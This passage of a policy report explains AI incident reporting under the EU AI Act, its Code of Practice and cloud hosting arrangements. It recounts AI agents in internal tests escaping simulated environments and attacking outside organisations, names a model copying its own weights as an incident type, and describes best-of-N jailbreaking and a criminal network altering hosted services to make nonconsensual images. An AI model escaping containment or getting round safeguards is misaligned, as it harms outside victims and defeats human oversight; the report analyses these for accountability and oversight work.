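The period starts on the day the provider or, in some cases, the deployer learns of the serious incident. This most naturally means that it starts when whoever has to report becomes aware of the incident. If a deployer waits three weeks before telling the provider, the provider's period has not yet begun, although the deployer has broken its duty to inform the provider immediately. If the provider does not answer, the deployer's period runs from the deployer's own awareness, so the 24 hours of waiting count towards it and would leave only one day under the two-day limit.

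The provider reports to the authority of each member state where the incident occurred. If the provider does not know the exact place, it goes by the deployer's business location under the draft. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, which under the EU's general product rules can include withdrawing or recalling the product. It must also notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not it has acted. The draft's entry on what the Commission should do next is one unfinished line about alerting other authorities.

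Under the Omnibus, the provider usually reports to the AI Office rather than to a national authority if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, or if the system is built into a very large online platform. The AI Office forwards the information to the authority in the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. Outside deployers remain under national supervision, so an employer in Poland would presumably notify the Polish authority, while a provider based in Ireland would report to the AI Office, which would inform the Irish authority.

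The reporting template that came with the draft has five sections, and OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025) lists administrative information and data about the system first. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* criticises the template for lacking a clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The same article lists a five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches and a final report within 60 days, but these come from the code of practice for general-purpose models, and a deployer of a high-risk system can ignore them.

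### A worked example

Suppose an ambulance service uses AI software to rank emergency calls, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The software came on the market in January 2028 and is not a medical device. On Monday 6 March 2028, it gives a man with chest pain a low priority, the ambulance arrives late, and he dies. A supervisor reviews the call that afternoon, suspects the ranking, and emails the provider at four o'clock, but the provider never answers.

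| Date | Day | Latest step within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 0 | The service becomes aware of the incident and contacts the provider |
| 7 March | 1 | After 24 hours of silence the provider counts as unreachable, and the service takes over its duty to report |
| 16 March | 10 | The service files the report |
| 23 March | 17 | The authority takes appropriate measures |

Seventeen days can therefore pass between the death and official measures without anyone missing a deadline that the Act sets in days. Some of this delay is still unlawful, because the supervisor suspected the software on the first day. The service should therefore report as soon as the duty passes to it, on 7 March, with an incomplete report if necessary. The authority's seven days would then end on 14 March.

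Waiting the nine days from 7 to 16 March would be lawful only if the service had not suspected the AI system's role earlier. That is hard to imagine, because a serious incident is by definition one that an AI system has led to, and it is difficult to know of one without suspecting the link. Still, an authority can more easily prove that a report missed day 10 than prove when a supervisor became suspicious, so day 10 may well become the working deadline.

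The service must also notify the authority under Article 26(5). If "immediately" means within 24 hours, the authority should hear of the death by the afternoon of 7 March. If the service believed it had to contact only the provider, the authority might not hear of the death until 16 March. The early notice probably does not start the authority's seven days, which run from the formal report under Article 73, but the authority can act sooner.

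The timetable can be slightly longer if the provider does answer. For example, if the provider first reads the email on 7 March and replies at once, its ten days end on 17 March and the authority's seven days end on 24 March. Meanwhile, other ambulance services may be using the same software, and Article 26(5) does not require the first service to warn them.

The longest delay may come before any of these periods begins. If nobody reviews the call until June, the limits run from June.

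### Exceptions

Article 26(5) does not cover the sensitive operational data of law-enforcement deployers. The exception concerns the data, so a police force should still give notice that an incident happened. If most of the details are operational, however, the notice may contain very little.

Article 73 has two exceptions to avoid double reporting. Under one, if other EU law already requires equivalent reports from the provider of a system for a listed use, the AI Act requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft applies this exception to entire sectors, such as energy and water. As an example of what providers would still report under the AI Act, it describes software that decides where to cut power and systematically chooses low-income areas. A blackout caused by the same software would be reported under the other laws, so the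 AI Act's two-day limit for infrastructure incidents would hardly ever apply in these sectors.

The draft seems to go further than the Act here. As worded, the rule in Article 73 depends on whether the provider itself is subject to the other law, and a small software company that sells to a waterworks may not be.

For medical devices, too, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, and deaths and injuries fall under the medical device rules. Software that suggests drug doses is often a medical device, so an overdose that kills a patient may not be reportable under Article 73. Article 26(5) has no matching exception, so it is unclear whether the hospital must still treat the death as a serious incident under that article. The suspected-risk duty still applies.

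AESIA reaches a different conclusion. Its guide lists medical devices among the exceptions, but says that a smart insulin pump is not one of them and that the provider must report any incident, because life is a fundamental right. By that reasoning, every death would count as an infringement of fundamental rights, and the exception would have almost no effect. A hospital that follows the guide will probably report more than it has to, which is a fairly minor mistake.

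Some products are outside Article 73 altogether, including cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The Omnibus added machinery to this group. The Commission must write comparable requirements, including on incident reporting, into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

The exemption for older systems may be the broadest. According to the Omnibus, it depends on when the first unit of a type and model came on the market. A provider can keep selling the same hiring tool after December 2027 without new duties as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private employers have no such deadline. An employer should therefore ask the vendor when the tool first came on the market and whether its design has changed significantly since the rules began to apply. Software changes often, so many tools will probably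 lose the exemption before long, but the Act does not precisely distinguish a routine update from a significant change.

### Penalties

A deployer that breaks Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extends this lower limit to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps. Each member state decides how far it fines public bodies, so the ambulance service in the example might face no fine.

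The list of infringements that carry this fine includes the deployer's duties under Article 26 but not the provider's duty to report serious incidents under Article 73. A provider with no procedure for reporting incidents can still face the fine, because the Act requires one as part of the quality management system. If a provider has a procedure but fails to report a particular death, the penalty depends on national law. The Omnibus closes this gap only for systems that the AI Office supervises, where the office can impose the higher fines for breaking any applicable provision.

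The Act sets a maximum fine for a deployer that fails to report an incident, but often leaves each country to set the fine for a provider that hides one. The reverse would have made more sense, because the provider usually has more to lose from publicity.

### What the Spanish guide recommends

AESIA's guide is not binding, and its current version dates from 10 December 2025, before the Omnibus. The agency planned to update it once the Omnibus passed. Although the guide's description of whom to notify is incomplete, its advice on preparation is useful. A deployer should:

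- write a procedure for serious incidents into its quality management or its internal rules on AI
- decide which members of staff contact the provider
- obtain the manual for the provider's reporting channel
- keep the contact details of the market surveillance authority on file
- find out which legal category the system belongs to, and learn which fundamental rights it could affect

AESIA gives the example of a system that helps decide on financial aid for poor families. An alarm shows that the proposed amount differs from what similar families received in the past, or that the system is disregarding a group such as single-parent families. The staff then open a request in the provider's ticket system. They should also notify the authority, since such discrimination may be a serious incident and is certainly a reason to suspect a risk.

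In both this example and the guide's other one, the insulin pump, the system itself raises the alarm. Many failures will not trigger an alarm. For example, a system that ranks families unfairly may be working exactly as designed. Adding complaints from the public and concerns from staff to the procedure would help a deployer catch such failures.

### What telling the provider first gains and loses

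Unlike the deployer or the authority, the provider knows how the system works, can check whether other customers have had the same failure, and can correct the fault for all of them. Deployers, according to recital 93 of the Act, are best placed to see how a system works in its actual setting, and can therefore notice risks that nobody foresaw during development. If the two talk early, they should produce a better report than either could write alone.

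The order also saves the authority some work. If forty hospitals notice the same fault, one report from the provider that analyses the cause is more useful than forty partial ones. But the hospitals must also notify the authority, so it still receives forty-one messages and has to recognise that they concern one fault. The Act provides no common case number to connect them.

The main drawback is that the provider has a conflict of interest. It decides, at least at first, whether a causal link is reasonably likely, and it may prefer to blame the user. It can also stop the deployer from taking over the formal report just by replying within 24 hours that it is looking into the matter, and it then has up to 15 days to file the report in most cases.

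The deployer's own notice to the authority guards against this, because the authority can then ask the provider why it has not filed a report. This safeguard fails if deployers believe they have to tell only the provider, so the error in the common summary is serious. Since the deployer must act immediately, it can write to the provider first and to the authority a few minutes later, which keeps nearly all the benefits of involving the provider.

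The safeguard is weaker for systems that the AI Office supervises. If the deployer notifies a national authority and the provider does not report, the national authority can ask the AI Office to act. The office then has up to four months to announce whether it will use its powers. The seven-day limit applies only once the office has received the provider's report.

People who use AI privately have no part in this procedure because they are not deployers, and neither are people affected by a system they don't use, such as rejected job applicants. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. But the article sets no deadline for a response, and complainants must allege a breach of the law, which is harder than describing a harm.

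Article 26(5) also would not have helped the maintainers of RubyGems in May 2026, even if it had already applied. They were not using OpenAI's agents, and collecting public documents from council websites is not a listed high-risk use.

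## Reporting harm from a general-purpose model in the EU

The AI Act does not require a business that deploys an ordinary chatbot or coding agent to report harm the system causes. Article 26(5) will require deployers to report serious incidents, but only for high-risk AI systems, and most chatbots and coding agents are not classed as high-risk. Under Article 55, only the provider of the underlying model has a duty to report.

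### What Article 55 requires

Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most capable class. They must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on systemic risk assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They also mentioned estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. The provider of a model outside the class has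 no duty under Article 55, however much harm the model contributes to.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them starting a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, Article 55 contains the only incident-reporting duty in the Act with much practical effect in December 2026.

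The duty to report serious incidents is hard to apply to a model because the definition of a serious incident covers failures of AI systems. A model harms people only as part of a system, such as a chatbot or an agent, which another company may have built. The model's provider therefore has to judge whether its model contributed to an event that the provider often did not see.

### The same fault in two products

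Suppose a large language model in the systemic-risk class sometimes confuses people who share a name. It attributes one Anna Novak's fraud conviction to another Anna Novak, a cook with no criminal record. A software firm built a hiring tool on this model and first sold it in January 2028, after the high-risk rules for hiring began to apply. Another firm built an ordinary office assistant on the same model.

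A hotel uses the hiring tool, which adds the conviction to the cook's profile and ranks the application last. The cook also runs a small catering business. The owner of a wedding venue asks the office assistant for background on Novak, reads about the conviction and cancels the contract.

Novak has lost work twice because of the same false statement. In its draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) gives misclassifications and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions, so both cases probably meet that part of the definition. Both also involve inaccurate personal data, which EU law restricts in order to protect a fundamental right. Each is arguably a serious incident, at least if the fault affects enough people to meet the draft's proposed "large scale" condition. But they produce very different reports:

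| | Hiring tool | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Business using the product | The hotel must tell the tool's provider and the market surveillance authority | The venue has no duty |
| Firm that built the product | Must report to the market surveillance authority, within 15 days at most | No duty |
| Developer of the model | Must report to the AI Office without undue delay, if it learns of the case | Must report to the AI Office without undue delay, if it learns of the case |
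| Anna Novak | May complain | May complain |

In the office assistant's case, only the developer must report, and it has to learn of the case from people who have no duty to tell it. The venue's owner may not realise that the answer was false. If the model were outside the systemic-risk class, nobody would have to report the case.

The hotel could also have used the office assistant to rank its applicants. Under Article 25, a business that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk can become its provider. The hotel would then have to file the full report under Article 73, though a small hotel is unlikely to know this.

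Other laws fill part of the gap. If a coding agent exposes customers' personal data, for example, the GDPR usually gives the business 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority. But the GDPR does not require that authority to tell the AI Office, and a coding agent that merely deletes a company's files may not trigger any report.

### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

"Without undue delay" is vague, but the Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines. The Code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident rules, and Meta refused to sign. None of the large Chinese developers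 was on the list.

In Commitment 9 of that chapter, which covers serious incidents, signatories promise to review "police and media reports, posts on social media, research papers, and incident databases" in addition to their own monitoring. They also promise to "facilitate the reporting of relevant information" by downstream providers, users and other third parties to the signatory or to the authorities.

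Signatories fulfil the second promise by telling outsiders about direct reporting channels, "if available". The Code does not require a signatory to open a channel, reply to a report or pass it on to the AI Office. Still, an outside observer can cite the commitment when asking a signatory where to send evidence.

The deadlines for a signatory's first report depend on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
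- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of secure storage
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights

These periods start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, so a developer could follow press coverage of an attack for weeks before any period began. An outside observer who has evidence that a particular model was involved should send it to the developer, keep proof of the date and ask for an acknowledgement. If the developer reports late, these records will help show when it knew.

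The first report must cover the dates, the harm and the victims, and the chain of events, all of which an outside observer can often supply. It must also cover the model, the evidence of its involvement, and what the company has done and recommends that authorities do. A root-cause analysis, with the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, can come later. A signatory may leave gaps as long as it records them.

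While an incident remains unresolved, the signatory must update its report at least every four weeks. The signatory resolves an incident by adopting measures to repair the harm where possible and to reduce the risk, and must submit a final report within 60 days of doing so. One report can cover several similar incidents that happen within the reporting period. This saves work but could make it harder for the AI Office to match a report with complaints from particular victims.

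A near miss does not require a report of its own. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses, while the Code treats them as possible reasons to revise a company's safety framework and risk assessments. When signatories report a serious incident, they must also include connected patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses.

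Hennis also points out that the Code's suggested monitoring methods include watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. RubyGems and the German wiki fit that description fairly well. But signatories can choose other methods, and by the Code's definition, this kind of monitoring starts only when a model goes on the market.

### Reporting events below the threshold

The wiki case shows how uncertain the reporting threshold is. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and Hennis finds no published evidence of a breach of fundamental rights. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* likewise says that no reporting period obviously applies when a model does something nobody intended but causes no concrete harm.

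According to The Next Web and Hennis, the Commission said on 7 September 2026 that OpenAI had nevertheless filed a report. The Commission did not say when OpenAI filed it or under which legal provision. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. The accounts seem to come from the same Commission briefing, so one is probably mistaken, but it is hard to tell which.

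If OpenAI did file, it may have had good reason to report an event that the law did not clearly cover. The Code says that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it less risky to report doubtful cases. act legal compares this with data-breach notification under the GDPR, where a report does not automatically lead to a penalty. It doubts whether the principle will hold in practice, as lawyers for a company under investigation probably would too.

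According to MLex (2025), the Commission published a standard template in November 2025 for providers to report on general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Code has no equivalent form for the hotel, the venue or the moderator of a wiki.

### Routes open to outsiders

Four routes can bring information to the authorities without going through the model's provider, but each is open to different people:

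| Route | Who may use it | What it must contain | Deadline for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a market surveillance authority (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | Grounds to think that someone has broken the AI Act | None in the Act |
| Complaint to the AI Office (Article 89) | Downstream providers | The model provider's point of contact; the facts; the provisions concerned and why the provider has broken them; anything else relevant | None in the Act |
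| The AI Office's whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a model provider | A suspected breach of the Act; the sender can remain anonymous | None in the Act |
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | The panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office | The model provider's point of contact; the facts and the reasons for concern; anything else relevant | None in the Act |

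Anna Novak could use only Article 85. But market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems, while the AI Office supervises the models inside them. A national authority may find that the office assistant broke none of the rules the authority enforces and that the fault lies in a model it does not supervise. The authority can tell the AI Office, but Article 85 gives Novak no right to insist on this or to learn the outcome.

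Article 89 suits the firm that built the hiring tool. As a downstream provider, it has logs and can test the model, so it could send the AI Office much better evidence than Novak could. But it has to allege an infringement, and a model that makes mistakes does not necessarily break the law. The firm would need to argue, for instance, that the model's provider failed to assess a systemic risk or to report a serious incident. It may also hesitate to accuse a supplier its product depends on.

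The whistleblower tool, which opened in November 2025, is for insiders such as a developer's employees and contractors. EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation since 2 August 2026. National whistleblower authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months, but these deadlines do not apply to the AI Office. The lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter had asked for a channel that gave whistleblowers equal rights, including response times.

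An alert from the scientific panel is the only one of these routes that does not depend on an alleged breach. The panel can send an alert when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter but does not have to. Outsiders cannot file an alert, though they can try to convince a panel member. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

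Article 85 is the only formal channel open to a wedding venue, a hosting company or a volunteer wiki moderator, unless they also build products on the model or work with its developer. They can also write to the AI Office informally. This is worth doing for a serious event, preferably with a copy to the national authority, but the Act does not say what the office must do with the letter.

### Whether an incident in internal testing counts

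The Hugging Face intrusion happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare, argues that this intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

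The argument against a duty to report starts with Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the German think tank cep, relies on this exemption and stresses that the model was unreleased and the evaluation internal. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also supports this argument because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* likewise treats the Article 55 duties as beginning at release, and reports OpenAI's statement that the unreleased model was the main driver of the intrusion.

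The European Commission takes a broader view. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code supports this reading, since its signatories accept that risk management covers development before and after release. Under Recital 97 of the Act, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. However, recitals help to interpret the articles but cannot override them, and the Code cannot extend the Act.

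The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data. An agent that escapes from a simulated environment onto the open internet is not part of a planned trial of that kind, so this exception probably does not apply.

The strongest reason to think the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable may be the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, the less powerful of the two models. If it was already on the EU market, the exemption for pre-release testing did not cover its part in the attack. The unreleased model may have done most of the damage, but a serious incident includes harm that a system causes indirectly, and the Code also covers a model's indirect involvement. This argument would not apply to a future escape that involved only an unreleased model.

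That would be an odd result, because developers often test their most capable models for months before release, and some models never reach the market. An outside victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model has been released, and usually cannot know which model was responsible. Two break-ins that look identical from outside could therefore have different legal consequences for reasons only the developer would know.

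Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model before release. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around when a product goes on the market. On this view, the gap results from the Act's basic design, and Commission guidance may not be enough to close it.

The Commission may be able to pursue a company over its safety precautions without first proving that the company owed an incident report. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would still have to show that the duties to take those precautions apply before release, so the research exemption could come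 up again in court.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU rules do not require an independent external investigation of an incident. Even with a clear duty to report, then, the AI Office may receive an account written entirely by the company whose model caused the harm. Evidence from outsiders is one of the few ways to check that account.

### The AI Office's requests for information in 2026

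The Commission first used its new powers in the week of 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent formal requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests cover how developers protect models from theft, give external evaluators access, use outside safety recommendations, and monitor models after release. Separate requests on copyright went to more than 30 companies.

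Companies must answer formal requests. If one does not, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also attacked outside organisations during tests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. Stanciuc dates the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to October, so they may have been separate from the August requests, but the public accounts do not make this clear.

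On the same day, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the questions on security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. That account relies on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which describes the matter as an investigation. The Commission has spoken only of requests for information.

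According to Uuk, the Commission had put further questions to both companies by 24 November. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. More than three months after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office still had to ask the developers for the number of incidents.

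Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, want the Commission to check the answers independently. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims. Victims and hosting companies could help, since they hold logs that the developer did not write.

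According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January 2027. A spokesperson for the Commission said the Commission was still assessing the replies. If the Commission finds an infringement, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

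## What cloud and hosting companies can see and whom they must tell

Cloud and hosting companies have no reporting duty as hosts under the AI Act or SB 53. They may have to report under cybersecurity or data-protection law, but those laws cover security failures, which many AI incidents don't involve. How much a host could report depends on what it hosts and what it has promised its customers.

### Three kinds of hosting

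Customers of a company that rents out computing power install their own software on its servers and chips. The company knows who holds the account, how the customer pays, which network addresses the customer connects from, how many chips are running and how much data moves in and out. It normally does not see prompts or outputs, because the customer's software handles them. Customers can also encrypt stored files with their own keys, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even in a server's memory, can prevent the company's staff from reading it. If someone runs an open-weight model on rented servers, the company may be the only outsider with any information about that use, and it mostly knows how much computing and data the customer uses.

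A cloud company can also run another company's model and charge customers for each use. Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform all work this way. The model needs prompts in readable form, so encrypting them on the way to the cloud does not hide them from whoever runs the model. Contracts are the main limit on the cloud company. Many customers have zero data retention, which means the company stores no prompts or outputs after the model answers.

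Other hosts, such as Hugging Face and RubyGems, store models, code or datasets for people to download. They can see the uploader's account, the files and the record of downloads, and can scan the files for malicious code. They cannot see what people do with a file on their own machines.

In the first two cases, resale hides much about who is using the service. The account holder may be a software firm whose thousands of users all look like one customer to the cloud company. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, a contract for the most capable models from other developers, requires resellers to impose equivalent obligations on many of their own customers. This requirement gives Google rights against those customers but does not identify which of them typed a prompt.

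### Whether the developer sees misuse in the cloud

When a customer uses a model through a cloud provider, the model's developer often cannot see the prompts, and in some cases nobody keeps them. Access and retention vary between clouds, and even between models in the same cloud.

| Cloud and model | What is stored by default | Can the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing, with an exception for suspected child abuse images | No |
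| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | Exchanges that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | No |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All exchanges, for up to 30 days | No |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models | Samples that the monitoring system flags for human review | No |
| Microsoft, Claude models | Content that Anthropic's safety systems flag, among other things | Yes, because Anthropic runs the service |
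| Google, OpenAI's flagship models | All exchanges, for up to 30 days | Its automated tools may analyse the logs |
| Google, Claude Fable 5 | All exchanges, for up to 30 days | Yes, the customer must agree to share them |

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs Bedrock, gives developers the least access to their hosted models. A developer delivers its model to AWS, which runs it in accounts that AWS owns and the developer cannot enter. In the spring of 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described automated monitoring with no human review and no storage of prompts or outputs. AWS might share anonymised statistics from its classifiers with developers. These could perhaps show a developer that attempts to misuse its model were rising, but not who was responsible.

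That arrangement changed in June with Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic considers capable enough to need closer monitoring. At first, Bedrock customers had to let AWS share their prompts with Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reported that the model was available for three days before Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw it, citing a US export-control directive. AWS has since restored the model on different terms. According to *Data retention*, published by AWS, the company now does the human review that Anthropic requires and does not currently share content with any developer. Customers who refuse this review cannot use the model.

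Microsoft likewise promises that prompts and outputs from OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud platform, are not available to OpenAI. Software checks for signs of repeated abuse, and authorised Microsoft employees can examine flagged samples. Approved customers can have storage and human review switched off. Microsoft acknowledges that it may then detect abuse less accurately.

For Claude models in Microsoft's cloud, by contrast, Anthropic operates the service itself, either on Azure's hardware or on its own, and reviews content that its safety systems flag, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Microsoft handles sales and billing. A victim who knows only that an AI product "runs on Azure" therefore cannot tell which company holds the evidence.

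Google logs all prompts and responses for the models it classes as "Advanced AI", which include every version of Claude Fable and OpenAI's flagship models. Both Google and the developer run automated checks on these logs, according to Google Cloud's description of its abuse monitoring. For Fable 5, the customer also has to switch on a feature that shares prompts and responses with Anthropic's safety team in real time. Google blocks this sharing by default for projects inside a protected network perimeter, and the customer has to ask Google's support staff to allow it.

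This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which says that retained data from Google's platform "stays in GCP", meaning Google's cloud. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic analyses the exchanges without keeping a copy, or one company's documentation may be out of date. A customer that has promised its own clients confidentiality should ask both companies in writing.

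Google's rules for its own Gemini models are looser. Google may log prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious and keep them for up to 90 days, but only for customers on its standard online terms. Customers with a negotiated master agreement, presumably the larger ones, are exempt by default.

### Why developers want stored prompts, and who receives the alerts

A filter that checks one exchange at a time will miss some attacks. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Each variation may look harmless, or like an isolated failure. Attackers running spying and extortion campaigns can also spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so a monitor has to store exchanges and compare them over time.

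Many customers found this unacceptable, particularly in regulated industries. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise that it had designed with more than 100 of them. Under the plan, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search the logs for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any alert directly to the customer. The customer's own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee needs to look at the logs.

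Alerting only the customer should work well against thieves, because a bank, for example, wants to know that someone has stolen its credentials. It works less well if the culprit is a senior employee or the customer would rather keep the matter quiet. The developer's legal deadlines may also never start if only the customer's staff read the alert. It is an open question whether an alert from Anthropic's own software counts as Anthropic's knowledge.

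Some of these customers are currently monitored less than they would be under either plan. Until the new system is ready, eligible organisations can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. On Bedrock, this lasts until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

An outside observer should contact both the cloud company and the developer within 30 days, because most of the logs described above are deleted after that unless someone has flagged them or a law requires the company to keep them. A business that uses Claude through Microsoft should send two identifiers from the affected response, "request-id" and "apim-request-id", so that Anthropic and Microsoft can find the same exchange in their separate systems. Anthropic also advises these customers to keep their own logs for at least 30 days, which is sensible for troubleshooting but much shorter than the six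 months that the AI Act will require of deployers of high-risk systems.

None of the three cloud companies publicly promises to tell a developer about each confirmed case of misuse, though private contracts may require it. They deal mainly with the account holder. AWS, for example, emails questions about suspected violations to the address on the account and may suspend a customer who does not answer. A company that never reads that mailbox could miss the only warning that someone is misusing its account.

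### The stolen keys at Microsoft

In one well-documented case, Microsoft itself discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' API keys, the codes that give a program access to a paid account, to generate illicit images with its Azure OpenAI service. Its investigation found that thieves had scraped the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*.

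According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group built a business on the keys by altering what the services would do and reselling access, along with detailed instructions for making nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139 and divides it into the tools' creators, suppliers and users.

Microsoft sued ten people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, about five months after the discovery. The court unsealed the case in January 2025. On 27 February, Microsoft announced its *[Proposed] Amended Complaint*, which names four of the defendants. The Record reported that Microsoft had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names.

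OpenAI could not easily have discovered any of this, because it has no access to prompts that customers send through Azure. The account holders could have noticed unexpected charges, but a bill shows only the volume of use. Microsoft could connect many customers' keys to one operation, which no single customer could do. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes the same scheme on Bedrock, where a thief sells access to the models and the account holder is responsible for the bill.

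The five months before the lawsuit show how long a host can lawfully investigate before the public hears anything. They are a poor measure of how fast Microsoft acted, because a company can cancel stolen keys long before it is ready to sue. The women and men in the images had no way of knowing that Microsoft held evidence about them.

No host seems to have published a similarly dated account of a case from 2026 in which it caught customers or thieves misusing a model it served. The closest case may be Storm-3168, the subject of a Microsoft report from 25 September 2026 in the security archive Malpedia. The report describes attacks on cloud systems in which AI agents used compromised service principals, which are accounts that belong to programs instead of people. Such attacks differ from misuse of a hosted model because the host can record the logins and commands on its own systems, but the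 agent's prompts may be on another company's servers.

### Reporting duties after a security breach

Several laws require breach reports whether or not AI was involved. The most important for hosts in the EU is NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive that each member state must write into national law. It covers cloud and data-centre companies, as well as medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors such as energy, health and transport.

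| Law | Who reports | Deadlines | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Organisations in listed sectors, including cloud companies | Early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident; fuller notice within 72 hours; final report one month after that notice | The national cybersecurity authority or incident response team |
| GDPR | The organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data | 72 hours after learning of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data-protection authority |
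| DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major and at most 24 hours after learning of it; an update within 72 hours of the first notice; a final report within a month of the update | The financial supervisor |
| CIRCIA, a 2022 US law on critical infrastructure | Organisations that the final rule covers | 72 hours for a covered incident; 24 hours after paying a ransom | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |

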